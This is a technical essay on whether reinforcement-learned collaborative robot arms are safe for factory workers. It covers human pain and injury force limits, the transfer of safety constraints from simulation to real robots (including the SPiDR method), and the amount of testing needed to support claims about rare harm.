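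Behrens and Elkmann also found that visual examination misses injuries that magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can detect. This weakens the evidence that people in the pain studies were unharmed. The Fraunhofer researchers checked for injuries by looking at and feeling the skin. Park and colleagues took 4,050 photographs, which showed mostly dents and redness, with four scratches and nothing severe. But they took them immediately after each test, and a deep bruise can take longer to appear. They had no reports of marks lasting until the next day, which is some reassurance about visible injuries but doesn't rule out deeper ones.

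For the example arm, the 2023 study reasonably supports the claim that pain limits usually prevent bruises on the hand and arm. It did not test the chest or face, so a safety officer who relies on pain limits there is extrapolating. A force just large enough to bruise a forearm is probably well below the force needed to break it, so occasional bruises under a pain limit do not imply a risk of fractures.

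### Whether pain limits make robots too slow

Some of the same researchers think that pain limits are stricter than necessary. Behrens and colleagues expect them to lead to slow robots and want a discussion about whether future standards should permit slightly more severe contact, such as contact up to the onset of injury. Han and colleagues propose limits based on maximum bearable pain. When they pressed on volunteers up to that point, few volunteers had bruises and none needed hospital treatment. At most sites, the maximum they could bear was well above the standard's limit. On the back of the hand, for example, the 75th percentile was 437 to 460 N, compared with a limit of 140 N.

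Setting a limit at the 75th percentile would be a worse problem for maximum bearable pain than for pain onset, because at that limit three in four people would have reached or passed the most they could bear. On the pelvic bone, three-quarters of the men in the study had reached their maximum by 178 N, just below the standard's present limit of 180 N.

The evidence on injury at these forces is not entirely clear either. Han and colleagues write that no skin reaction reached grade 3 on their scales, a grade that includes purpura (purple patches), but the captions for two of their sample photographs describe grade 3 reactions. Most of their volunteers also had some soreness at the breastbone and the base of the neck when a specialist pressed there one or two days later.

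A limit set at the onset of injury would be easier to justify if researchers had measured that onset for each part of the body. If the threefold ratio held for the chest, injury would start to be a concern at about 330 N, and the example arm could move at 0.74 m/s instead of 0.25 m/s. The standard's existing chest limit of 280 N would then allow a good deal of pain and leave only a small margin before bruising.

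How much a pain limit slows production depends on the task, and the example arm, with a minute for each part, has time to slow down. At the fitted threshold of 47 N, which would spare 19 in 20 people from pain in a clamped hand, the arm could move at 0.05 m/s and cover the last 30 cm in less than six seconds. The objection is stronger on a fast assembly line, where the alternative may be a fence or a robot that stops whenever someone comes near.

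### Sharp edges

None of these limits covers sharp parts. The narrower contact surface that Behrens and colleagues used had rounded edges and a face of about 2 cm². The 2016 specification does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot. A framework that Behrens and colleagues cite classes a contact area of 0.5 cm² as sharp. The bracket in the earlier example touched the worker's chest with an edge of that size, so calculating a safe speed from a pressure limit would not be justified. Kirschner and colleagues confirm that the contact data in ISO's 2025 standard do not cover edged or pointed objects.

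Researchers cannot ethically cut volunteers, so they use animal tissue. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (Kirschner, Yang et al., 2024) reports 720 impacts on pig feet, whose anatomy is similar to that of human hands. One pendulum held the specimen and could swing back like an arm. A second pendulum, representing a robot with an effective mass of 3 to 9 kg, struck the specimen at 0.25 to 2 m/s with a metal wedge, a pointed corner or a thin sheet.

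The impacts cut the skin in 333 of the 714 valid tests and damaged tendon or bone in another 19. Cuts were much less common at low speeds. With the heavier of two simulated arms, the pointed corner cut the skin in 63 per cent of impacts over the full range of speeds, 32 per cent of those at up to 1 m/s and 17 per cent of those below 0.5 m/s. The wedge and the sheet caused no cuts below 0.5 m/s, and no impact at up to 1 m/s damaged tendon or bone.

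These results apply to a hand that can move away, along with the mass of at least part of the arm. In an earlier experiment by the same group, with the specimen fixed in place, impacts at 0.25 m/s and above easily cut the skin, and the masses that left only an imprint were mostly below 4 kg. A 4 kg mass at 0.25 m/s has a kinetic energy of 0.125 joules. The example arm, with an effective mass of 10 kg, has about the same energy at 0.16 m/s, the speed limit for a clamped hand:

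$$\tfrac12\times 10\times 0.16^2\approx 0.13\ \text{J}$$

If energy predicts cuts reasonably well, the arm could cut a trapped finger with a sharp bracket while staying within the speed limit. The 0.30-joule cap in the *ContactRL* trials would not rule this out either.

Real contacts are often glancing, and in the 2026 experiment Kirschner and colleagues tested whether this makes them worse. They struck pig feet 1,080 times, at angles of 45 and 70 degrees and speeds of 1 to 2 m/s, and recorded 107 cuts, 50 abrasions and 7 tendon injuries. Cuts were three times as common at 70 degrees, the angle closer to a direct hit, as at 45 degrees. They conclude that glancing contacts with a free hand cause fewer injuries than perpendicular ones, so limits from perpendicular tests should be cautious enough for both.

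Pig feet are an imperfect substitute for human hands because their skin can be thinner or thicker than the skin on the back of a human hand, and an imprint on dead tissue does not show whether a living hand would have bruised. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which shapes and speeds are dangerous than about exact limits. An integrator can still act on them, for example by having the arm carry sharp parts in a tray.

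### People and contacts outside the tests

The physicians who advised Behrens and colleagues ruled out all tests on the neck muscle. Behrens and Pliske explain that a load there could affect nerves that control vital functions, making the volunteer lose consciousness and fall. Other groups have pressed slowly on the neck, but none of these experiments struck it. The proposed impact limits for the neck are therefore estimates scaled up from other sites. The 2019 report derived 80 N from the value for the chewing muscle, and the 2022 paper derived 110 N from the value for the temple. Neither figure is strong enough evidence to let the arm move at neck height. The tests did not include the eyes or the throat either.

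The volunteers were healthier than many workforces. Behrens and colleagues accepted people between 16 and 67 but excluded anyone with a condition that might cause complications. Han and colleagues excluded people with conditions including diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease. Factories employ people with all of these conditions. Someone who takes blood-thinning medication may bruise at a force that would not bruise a healthy volunteer, and someone with nerve damage may not feel the pain that serves as a warning under the limits.

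No experiment tested children or frail older people, so the limits would be a poor basis for using the same arm in a home, a school or a care home. This matters less in a factory that admits only working adults. Age affects pain even among working adults. In the study by Park and colleagues, men under 30 had lower thresholds than older men at every site, by about 30 per cent at the shoulder and neck.

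The laboratory contacts were also simpler than those at a workbench. Han and colleagues did not measure how the body part moved after an impact. A worker who jerks a hand away from the gripper could hit the bench or fall against a shelf and be injured, even if the first contact was below the limit.

Finally, the experiments measured single contacts or short series, with pauses of a few seconds to several minutes. In the bruising study, Behrens and Elkmann planned more than seven days between impacts, which gave the tissue time to recover. The worker at the example arm has one minute between handovers, and a force that is painless once might still cause soreness or injury by the end of the week.

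## Whether simulated safety survives on the real robot

Force limits protect the worker only if the real arm stays within them, and training in simulation shows only that the simulated arm does. The third premise is that the real arm will too. Experiments on real robots support this for some limits on motion, such as how far a joint may turn. The evidence for contact force is much weaker, and simulators barely represent the people who could be hurt.

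### Success and safety can transfer separately

The part of the sim-to-real gap that matters for safety is the difference in expected cost:

$$\Delta_c = J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_c^{\text{sim}}(\pi)$$

Training tends to push the simulated cost up to the budget, which leaves no room for the cost to be higher on the real robot. If the example arm has a cost of 0.01 in simulation and 0.015 in reality, the worker receives 0.9 over-limit contacts an hour instead of 0.6, even if the success rate stays the same.

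A short delay could have this effect. Suppose the real controller takes 20 ms longer to stop the arm than the simulated one, and the motors keep the arm moving at 0.16 m/s in the meantime. The gripper then travels 3.2 mm further. The worker still gets the part, so the reward hardly changes. But if the worker's hand is trapped against the bench, the extra travel adds 240 N of force under the standard's model, which treats the hand as a spring with a stiffness of 75 N/mm. That increase alone is well over the 140 N limit.

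As and colleagues found a similar split between reward and safety on a four-legged robot. A policy trained by the usual method earned about as much reward on the real robot as a more cautious policy, but it violated a limit on joint movement that it had satisfied in simulation.

A real robot can also fail at its task yet remain safe. If the real joints have more friction than the simulated ones, the gripper may stop short of the worker's hand, so the handover fails but nobody is hurt. He et al. report a similar result for a wheeled robot, whose success rate fell on real hardware while their measure of safety stayed the same. But the robot collided more often, so the result depends on how they defined "safe".

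### Where simulators go wrong

Contact is hard to simulate because its equations change abruptly. In their survey of contact-rich tasks, Zhang and colleagues explain that a robot switches between free motion, impact, sticking and sliding, each with its own constraints. Motion and force also depend closely on each other. Commanding a position slightly beyond a stiff surface produces a large force, so a position error too small to affect the task can still cause an injury.

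The simulated controller may be wrong as well. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes a robot for moving people between a bed and a wheelchair. The simulator calculated joint torques with an idealised formula, but the researchers did not know the exact equations of the real robot's controllers, and the real torques differed substantially. The simulator also held the wheelchair in place, so some policies learned to push against it hard enough to tip over a real one. The researchers solved this by enlarging the simulated chair's collision shape, so that the real robot no longer touched the chair. This is a sensible fix, but it avoids the contact instead of simulating it correctly, and a robot that hands parts to people cannot always avoid contact.

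Sensor noise can make the arm misjudge where the worker's hand is. A simulator that matched the arm when it was new may also no longer match it once the joints have loosened and the gripper pads have worn down to a harder surface.

Human behaviour is the hardest part to simulate accurately. Mulkana and colleagues argued that their flat, fingerless hand could closely mimic a real one if its mass and friction were accurate, but a real worker's hand also moves on its own. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the simulated person in Human-Robot Gym mostly replays recorded movements, so a push from the robot does not move the body realistically. The benchmark's own simulated person has soft tissue and joints that yield to a push, but does not react deliberately.

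A real worker may snatch a hand away, lean on the arm or reach under the gripper to catch a falling part. Engineers can vary the position and speed of a simulated hand, but they can include these actions only if they think of them. Workers may also change their habits because of the robot. Someone who has taken thousands of parts from it without trouble may stop watching it, so recordings from the first week could be a poor guide to how workers behave over the first year.

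### Training across many simulators

Domain randomization is the usual way to prepare a policy for an inaccurate simulator. Engineers choose ranges for uncertain properties such as friction, mass and motor strength, and train the policy in many simulators with different values. Let $\xi$ stand for one set of values and $J_c^{\xi}$ for the expected cost in that simulator. The constraint is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\big]\le d$$

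This limits the average over the simulators, so low costs in some can offset a high cost in another. Suppose the example arm stays within its force limit in nine simulators but exceeds it in 10 per cent of handovers in the tenth, where the joints respond slowly. The average cost is 0.01, which meets the budget. If the real arm behaves like the one in the tenth simulator, it contacts the worker with too much force six times an hour.

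Apart from the problem of averaging, a policy can be unsafe on the real robot even when every simulator is close to reality. In an example from As and colleagues, a robot chooses between two actions, each of which may lead to a state that earns reward but also incurs cost. For instance, the first action might lead there with probability 0.6 in every simulator and the second with probability 0.5, while the real probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. If the budget allows a probability of 0.6, training picks the first action because it earns more reward, but on the real robot only the second stays within budget. Reweighting the simulators would not reveal this, because they all underestimate both probabilities by 0.1.

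Training across a wider range of simulators does not necessarily help either. In an experiment by As and colleagues, a simulated race car trained with increasingly varied throttle settings still broke its constraint in a more realistic simulator.

### How SPiDR allows for the gap

SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators may be wrong. It starts from an upper bound on the real cost:

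$$J_c^{\text{real}}(\pi)\le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_c^{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,W_{\xi}(s,a)\right]$$

The first term on the right is the average simulated cost. The second allows for the mismatch between the simulators and reality. $W_{\xi}(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the next state in simulator $\xi$ and in reality, after the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the simulator and reality are both deterministic, this is the distance between the two next states. The inner average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator.

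$L$ is the most the expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state, so it converts an error in the state into an error in cost. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for errors building up over many steps.

The bound can be demanding for contact. Suppose that moving the example arm's gripper by 1 cm changes the expected cost by at most 0.01, so $L$ is 1 per metre. If the simulators misplace the gripper by 0.1 mm at every step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the mismatch term is

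$$\frac{0.99}{0.01}\times 1\times 0.0001 \approx 0.0099$$

This is almost the whole budget of 0.01. The term would be larger for a cost that changes more sharply with position, as contact force can do near a stiff surface.

As and colleagues prove that a policy is safe on the real robot if its simulated cost stays within budget after adding the worst mismatch over all the simulators at each step. Nobody can calculate this penalty without data from the real robot, however, so SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement between simulators. It asks $n$ simulators to predict the next state from the same state and action, and adds up the variances of the predictions:

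$$U(s,a)=\sum_{j}\operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\ldots,s'_{n,j}\big)$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the next state predicted by simulator $i$. For example, if four simulators with different friction predict that the gripper will move 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 mm, the variance is 0.05 mm². If all four predict 1.3 mm, the variance is zero.

The algorithm changes ordinary domain randomization only slightly:

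1. Draw a set of simulators for running the policy and, for each of them, a further group of $n$ simulators for measuring disagreement.
2. At each step, let the policy choose an action, and record the reward and cost.
3. Have the $n$ simulators predict the next state, and calculate $U(s,a)$.
4. Replace the cost $c$ with $c+w\,U(s,a)$, where $w$ is the penalty weight.
5. Train the policy with any constrained learning method, so that the total of these larger costs stays within the budget.

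The policy therefore learns to avoid situations whose outcome depends heavily on uncertain properties. If a fast approach to the worker's hand ends differently at different levels of friction, it uses more of the budget than a slow approach that ends the same way in every simulator.

The extra predictions add little computing time. In tests on three simulated walking and running tasks, eight simulators per group were enough to keep the policy within budget, and training with up to 32 took only slightly longer.

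### Tests on a car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation for two real robots, a fast remote-controlled car and a small four-legged robot called the Unitree Go1. They tested the policies in five trials on the car and ten on the Go1.

On the Go1, the cost was 1 at every step in which any joint was beyond 75 per cent of its limit in either direction, because extreme movements can make the legs hit each other. On the car, the cost was 1 whenever the car left the permitted area, plus its kinetic energy whenever it came within an obstacle's radius, so a crash counted for more than a gentle touch.

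| Method | Race car | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|
| SPiDR | Within budget | Within budget; completed every trial |
| Domain randomization | Over budget; often overshot the target | Over budget; reward similar to SPiDR's |
| Smaller training budget | Over budget | – |
| RAMU | – | Followed commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest |

Domain randomization had met both budgets in simulation, so it failed in the transfer to the real robot. As and colleagues found the same contrast when they repeated the Go1 experiment with a different learning algorithm.

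The simplest alternative to SPiDR is to train with a smaller cost budget, which leaves a margin for error. Lowering the car's budget to 7.5, and then to zero, reduced the cost on the real car, but it stayed too high, partly because the learning method could not find a policy that met a budget of zero even in simulation. A uniform margin also makes the robot equally cautious everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

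RAMU, an earlier method for learning under uncertain dynamics, is a weaker comparison. It trained in a single simulator without domain randomization, and As and colleagues think this is probably why the robot fell.

These results are good evidence that SPiDR can preserve some constraints on motion without making a robot useless. The trials included no people and did not measure contact force, so for the example arm they support a limit on approach speed more than a limit on the force against a worker's hand. There were also few trials, although that matters less for a cost that accumulates over many steps than for a rare injury.

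### Errors that all the simulators share

Disagreement measures how much the simulators' predictions differ, not how far they are from the real robot's behavior. Suppose all four simulators in the earlier example leave out the real controller's 20 ms delay, so the gripper moves 4.5 mm instead of the predicted 1.0 to 1.6 mm. The variance of the predictions is still 0.05 mm². If all four had predicted 1.3 mm, the penalty would have been zero, but the average error would have been the same.

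As and colleagues' theory excludes this case by assumption. They assume that the real dynamics lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the average simulator and that the predictions always have some minimum spread. Under these and a few technical conditions, they prove that with high probability

$$\max_{\xi}W_{\xi}(s,a)\le C_1U(s,a)+C_2\varepsilon+R_n$$

As engineers add simulators, the remainder $R_n$ shrinks towards zero roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the term $C_2\varepsilon$ does not shrink, because it represents a mismatch that more simulators of the same kind cannot remove.

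The theorem measures $\varepsilon$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite when a real outcome has zero probability under the average simulator. If the real gripper moves 4.5 mm and no simulated gripper does, no finite $\varepsilon$ satisfies the assumption. Adding random noise to the simulators would make the divergence finite, but the spread it adds need not be related to the delay missing from the simulators.

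A large enough penalty weight could still compensate for a shared error, but choosing the weight requires knowledge of the real robot. As and colleagues suggest starting with a weight that makes the penalty about as large as the cost, then testing on the real system and lowering the weight until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first trial is safe only if the starting weight is high enough, and the later steps deliberately use up the safety margin. For the example arm, engineers would have to tune the weight with a measuring instrument in place of the worker.

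Some evidence suggests that SPiDR can cope with shared errors in practice. In one simulated test, the race car trained with a simplified model that left out the forces between tyres and ground, and was then tested in a simulator that included them. SPiDR was the only method that stayed within budget, probably because the training simulators' predictions differed most at high speed, where tyre forces also matter most, so the penalty slowed the car in the right places. In all six of the study's simulated tasks, the penalty was larger than the measured difference in cost between training and testing, though only barely for a walking humanoid.

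A speed-related penalty could similarly protect the worker when the simulators omit a delay, but it would do little about omissions unrelated to speed. For example, if every simulator models the hand as a flat plate, none of them can show a finger getting caught in the gripper. An assessor should therefore check what the simulators have in common as well as which properties the engineers varied.

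*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* adds that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the particular policy in its actual environment, so that policy still needs to be tested there.

### Five hundred runs around obstacles

He and colleagues ran many more real trials in their navigation study. They trained a policy with a constraint on conditional value at risk, checked how it would respond to small errors in its observations, and then ran it 500 times on a real robot.

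| Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs with a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| States rated safe, all runs | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| States rated safe, successful runs | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| States rated safe, runs with a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

He et al. conclude from the nearly identical safety rates that the policy kept its verified safety margins on the real robot. But the robot collided in 40 of 500 runs (8 per cent), whereas the simulated rate would have produced eight or nine collisions. The fivefold increase is approximate because the simulated rate varied considerably between training runs, but a safety officer would still care more about the collisions than the safety rate.

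The safety rate is the share of recorded states in a run that counted as safe. For each state, the researchers assumed that every observation could be wrong by up to 0.01 and used *reachability analysis* to bound the speeds and turning rates the network could then choose. They combined the lowest, middle and highest speeds with the lowest, middle and highest turning rates, and calculated where each of the nine combinations would take the robot during one control interval. The state counted as safe if none led to a collision.

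A robot can pass this test at almost every moment of a run and still crash at the end. Runs in the study averaged about 90 states. At the average rate for real runs that ended in a collision, about 82 states in a run of that length would count as safe. A few more crashes therefore barely lower the overall rate, and the small rise in the rate for successful runs was enough to offset their effect.

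The test also relies on a simplified model of how the robot moves, checking whether the network's commands would be safe if the robot moved as the model predicts. He and colleagues attribute the lower success rate partly to sensor noise and delays in the real robot's movements, but the test does not model those delays. The assumed error of 0.01 matched the noise setting used in training and was not measured on the real sensor. Only the bounds on the network's commands have a formal guarantee, and the researchers state that the collision check does not prove that the whole system is safe.

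Kim and colleagues count robustness as evidence of safety only when it is explicitly linked to reducing a hazard. By that standard, the nearly unchanged safety rate is weak evidence that the robot would avoid collisions, though it is good evidence that the network responded consistently to small errors.

The laboratory was a fairly easy test of transfer. Its layout matched the simulation, where the robot had driven around eight cylinders in a square arena with 10 m sides. The test was made harder by using a Clearpath Jackal instead of the simulated TurtleBot3, but the obstacles did not include people, who might walk, turn or reach out. A policy for the example arm would face those unpredictable movements as well as the errors that caused the extra collisions here.

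### Validating simulated contact forces

Engineers can check simulated motion by sending the same commands to the simulator and the real arm and comparing the joint positions. Closely matching positions do not validate the simulated contact forces, because a position error of one millimetre against a trapped hand changes the force by 75 N in the standard's model.

A better first step is to simulate the measuring instrument. Its spring and damping are known, unlike those of an individual worker's hand, so differences between simulated and measured force come mainly from the model of the robot. Engineers could repeat the comparison at different speeds, postures and stiffnesses, and keep some measurements out of the calibration to test whether the simulator predicts new contacts.

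Suitable equipment already exists. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes tests of a safety layer that limits an arm's contact energy. For clamped contact, the researchers used a certified instrument with adjustable stiffness. For free contact, they let the robot hit a pendulum and calculated the transferred energy from how high it swung. None of the measured forces exceeded its limit. These experiments tested the real arm's protection, but the same measurements could also be used to test a simulator.

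Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, ran the same task in a simulator and on a real arm. The arm hit three hanging buckets of stones, which represented free human arms, and a fixed instrument, which represented a clamped body part. Although they tried to match the simulated buckets to the real ones, when the arm moved at 0.6 m/s and stopped at every contact, it stopped about eight times per task in reality and 4.5 times in simulation. They attributed the difference mainly to how the buckets swung, since a bucket could swing back and hit the arm again.

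The simulator ranked the collision strategies in the same order as the real tests, which is enough for choosing between designs, but the researchers warn against comparing the absolute numbers. An assessor needs those numbers to know how many contacts the worker will receive, and here the simulator would have understated them by almost half.

Rustler and colleagues also compared measured forces with estimates from the standard's formula. For 60 impacts on the instrument at 0.4 m/s, the formula gave 175 N with the more exact effective mass and 210 N with a simpler one. The measured forces averaged 98 N, with a standard deviation of 44 N. The researchers had put foam on the instrument to keep the arm's safety system from interrupting the tests, and they estimate that the forces would have been 117 ± 53 N without the foam.

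The researchers call the formula conservative, which is true of the average contact but less certain for the hardest ones. If the corrected forces followed a normal distribution, about one impact in seven would have exceeded 175 N. They present their setup as a demonstration, not a complete safety validation, and expect that some physical measurements will always be necessary before deployment.

The formula can also underestimate the force. In one of Kirschner and colleagues' tests of a clamped hand, the instrument measured 413 N, but the formula had predicted 280 N. If a simulator had the same relative error, it would show a real force of 140 N as 95 N. The engineers could allow for this by training with a limit of 95 N, though only for the speeds and postures they had measured. Separate results for underestimates and overestimates are therefore more useful than an average error, because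 an underestimate may injure someone, whereas an overestimate slows the robot down.

Validating the simulated person takes further evidence. He, Yuan and colleagues had a robot arm push against a medical manikin, and adjusted the simulated forearm and abdomen until their resistance matched the measurements. This improves on a rigid plate, but the upper arm used the forearm's values without being tested separately, and the researchers did not measure how the surface recovered after a push. A manikin may also be softer or stiffer than a person, and matching controlled pushes does not show that the model is accurate for sudden impacts.

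They then used the model to test policies for bathing a patient. One controller completed 72.9 per cent of its simulated tasks, but only 56.4 per cent when success also required touching the right part of the body and staying within force limits. These limits were deliberately set at 35 per cent of published pain limits. At the full pain limits, the success rate was 72.1 per cent, so the stricter limits caused almost all of the drop. An accurate contact model is therefore of limited use to an assessor until someone has also justified the force limits.

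A manikin cannot show how a worker will react. Researchers would need to record how quickly people pull back, where they move the hand and what they do when a part slips, and then check whether the simulated people show the same range of behavior. The *ContactRL* trials are a limited basis for this because the participants had instructions to be cautious. Trials with distracted or hurried volunteers would be more informative, but researchers could run them safely only at speeds too low to injure a trapped hand. For faster contacts, they would still have to combine instrument measurements with assumptions about how people move.

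## How much testing a claim about rare harm needs

Trials with real people and real contacts avoid the simulator's errors, but engineers can run only a limited number. The fourth premise is that they have run enough trials to support the rate they claim. A few hours of handovers can support a claim about events that happen once in a hundred handovers. Serious injury has to be far rarer, and the number of trials needed grows in proportion to that rarity.

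### What a clean run supports

Suppose the example arm completes $n$ handovers and never exceeds the force limit. If every handover has the same probability $p$ of exceeding it, independently of the others, a clean run has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

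In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

For the arm, 300 clean handovers, which take five hours, support a claim that fewer than 1 in 100 handovers involve a hard contact. That is enough to check a cost budget of 0.01, which still allows 0.6 hard contacts an hour. The 360 clean handovers in the *ContactRL* trials support a limit of 0.83 per cent, or one hard contact every two hours at the arm's pace. Even if all 500 runs in the navigation study had been free of collisions, they would have supported only a limit of 0.6 per cent.

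The same reasoning works for a rate per hour. If harm occurs at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of $T$ hours without harm is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so the engineers need $T\approx 3/\lambda$. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million per hour, roughly the reliability that standards require of a robot's safety functions, they need 3 million hours without harm. One arm working day and night would take about 340 years and complete 180 million handovers. A hundred arms, each with a worker beside it, would take 3.4 years.

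The 95 per cent means that an arm worse than the claim would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this arm is safe. A good arm can also fail. If its true rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times better than the claim, it still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one hard contact in 300 handovers. To allow for one hard contact and still support the same limit, the engineers would need to plan about 475 handovers in advance, because extending a failed test until it passes makes a bad arm more likely to pass.

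### Which trials count

The formula assumes independent trials, but consecutive handovers involve the same worker, batch of parts and gripper wear. If every handover in a block of ten had the same outcome, 300 handovers would amount to 30 independent trials, and the upper limit would rise from 1 to 9.5 per cent. The *ContactRL* trials involved 12 people. If the outcome depends mostly on how a person holds out a hand, the sample size is closer to 12 than to 360, and the limit is about 22 per cent.

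Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for one kind of dependence between tests by giving the software a separate, unknown probability of failing again immediately after a failure. An integrator can also reduce dependence between trials by using more people and spreading the handovers over many days.

The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the robot will work. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody could yet convert a figure from one environment to another. Suppose the arm presses too hard in 5 per cent of handovers to left-handed workers, who take a tenth of the parts. Engineers who recruit only right-handed volunteers could run a million handovers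 without a hard contact, yet in the factory about one handover in 200 would involve one.

Records from normal operation are more representative, but they may lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned movement or intervenes. A log that records only "failure" does not distinguish an unnecessary intervention from a missed danger. They found that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. Also, if the monitor stops the arm and nobody is hurt, the log does not show whether the worker was in danger. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the stop, usually with a simulator.

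After a policy update, the count of tests starts again from zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a repair can undo earlier evidence, because it may introduce a new fault, and there is no upper limit on how much worse that fault could make the system. Retraining a neural network is riskier in this respect than correcting a line of code, because it can change every parameter at once. Engineers who retrain the arm to drop fewer parts may also change how it approaches the hand.

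### The limits of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before robot-learning researchers did. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure must be one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies tested at once.

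They also examine *reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers find and fix its bugs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

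Testing faster than real time helps most with slow systems, such as the example arm, which performs one handover a minute. If each handover takes ten seconds of simulated time, 4,000 simulated arms running in parallel at normal speed could complete 180 million in just over five days. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, warn that easy simulated testing makes other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the rule for judging each result can be trusted. For the arm, these doubts concern the simulator and its contact model, so five days of simulation without a failure would not settle whether the real arm is safe.

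Neither pair of researchers showed that testing is useless. Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit, because what a test can support depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, recommends statistical testing of software but also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. A target of one in a million per hour is a thousand times less demanding than the usual aircraft requirement of one in a billion. A maker with 1,000 arms in continuous use would accumulate 3 million hours in about four months. Because those hours would come only after the arms went to work, they could not justify switching on the first one.

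### Evidence from before the test

The $3/n$ rule ignores anything known about the arm before testing. Bayesian methods start from a *prior*, a probability distribution for what the assessor believes about the failure rate before testing, and update it with the results. Statisticians disagree about which prior to use when no failure has occurred. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends basing the prior on all the available information, because supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reply in effect that an assessor rarely has grounds for a complete distribution. When the data contain few or no failures, any unjustified detail in the prior can determine the result.

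Their alternative is *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the rate is below $\epsilon$". The method then considers every prior that fits this belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. For a clean test, the amount of testing needed to claim a rate below $p$ with confidence $c$ comes to approximately

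$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the prior confidence that the rate is below $\epsilon$.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars, using the fatality rate of human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as the benchmark. Without prior evidence, an assessor needs 275 million fatality-free miles to claim with 95 per cent confidence that a car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles. One who is only 10 per cent confident of this needs 476 million, more than an assessor with no prior evidence.

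For the arm, the claim is a rate of one in a million per hour, and the prior belief is in a rate of one in a hundred million. The same calculation then gives about 750,000 hours of testing at 90 per cent prior confidence and 5.2 million at 10 per cent. The smaller figure is still 86 years for one arm. At 95 per cent prior confidence the formula requires no testing, because the assessor already believes the claim strongly enough, so the case for the arm rests entirely on the reasons for that belief.

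For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on relatively simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. A learned policy is a much weaker basis for a prior, because a clean record in simulation is evidence about the real arm only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. An assessor could more easily justify 90 per cent confidence in a monitored speed limit than in the policy it restrains.

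Prior evidence can also reduce the testing needed after an update, though by less than one might hope. Suppose the first version of the car has completed its 69 million clean miles. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can transfer all of them. If the assessor is only 99 per cent confident, the new version needs another 19 million miles, and at 80 per cent it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original requirement because the assessor has replaced a strong belief about the car's own safety with a weaker belief about how the two versions compare. For a retrained handover policy, engineers would need a good argument to justify even 80 per cent confidence.

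Staged deployment is another way to use limited evidence. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which a small early deployment limits exposure to risk, and each period of safe operation supports a somewhat longer one. The factory could start with one arm and a few shifts. This limits how many people an unsafe policy could hurt, but it does not reduce the total evidence needed to show that the rate of harm is low.

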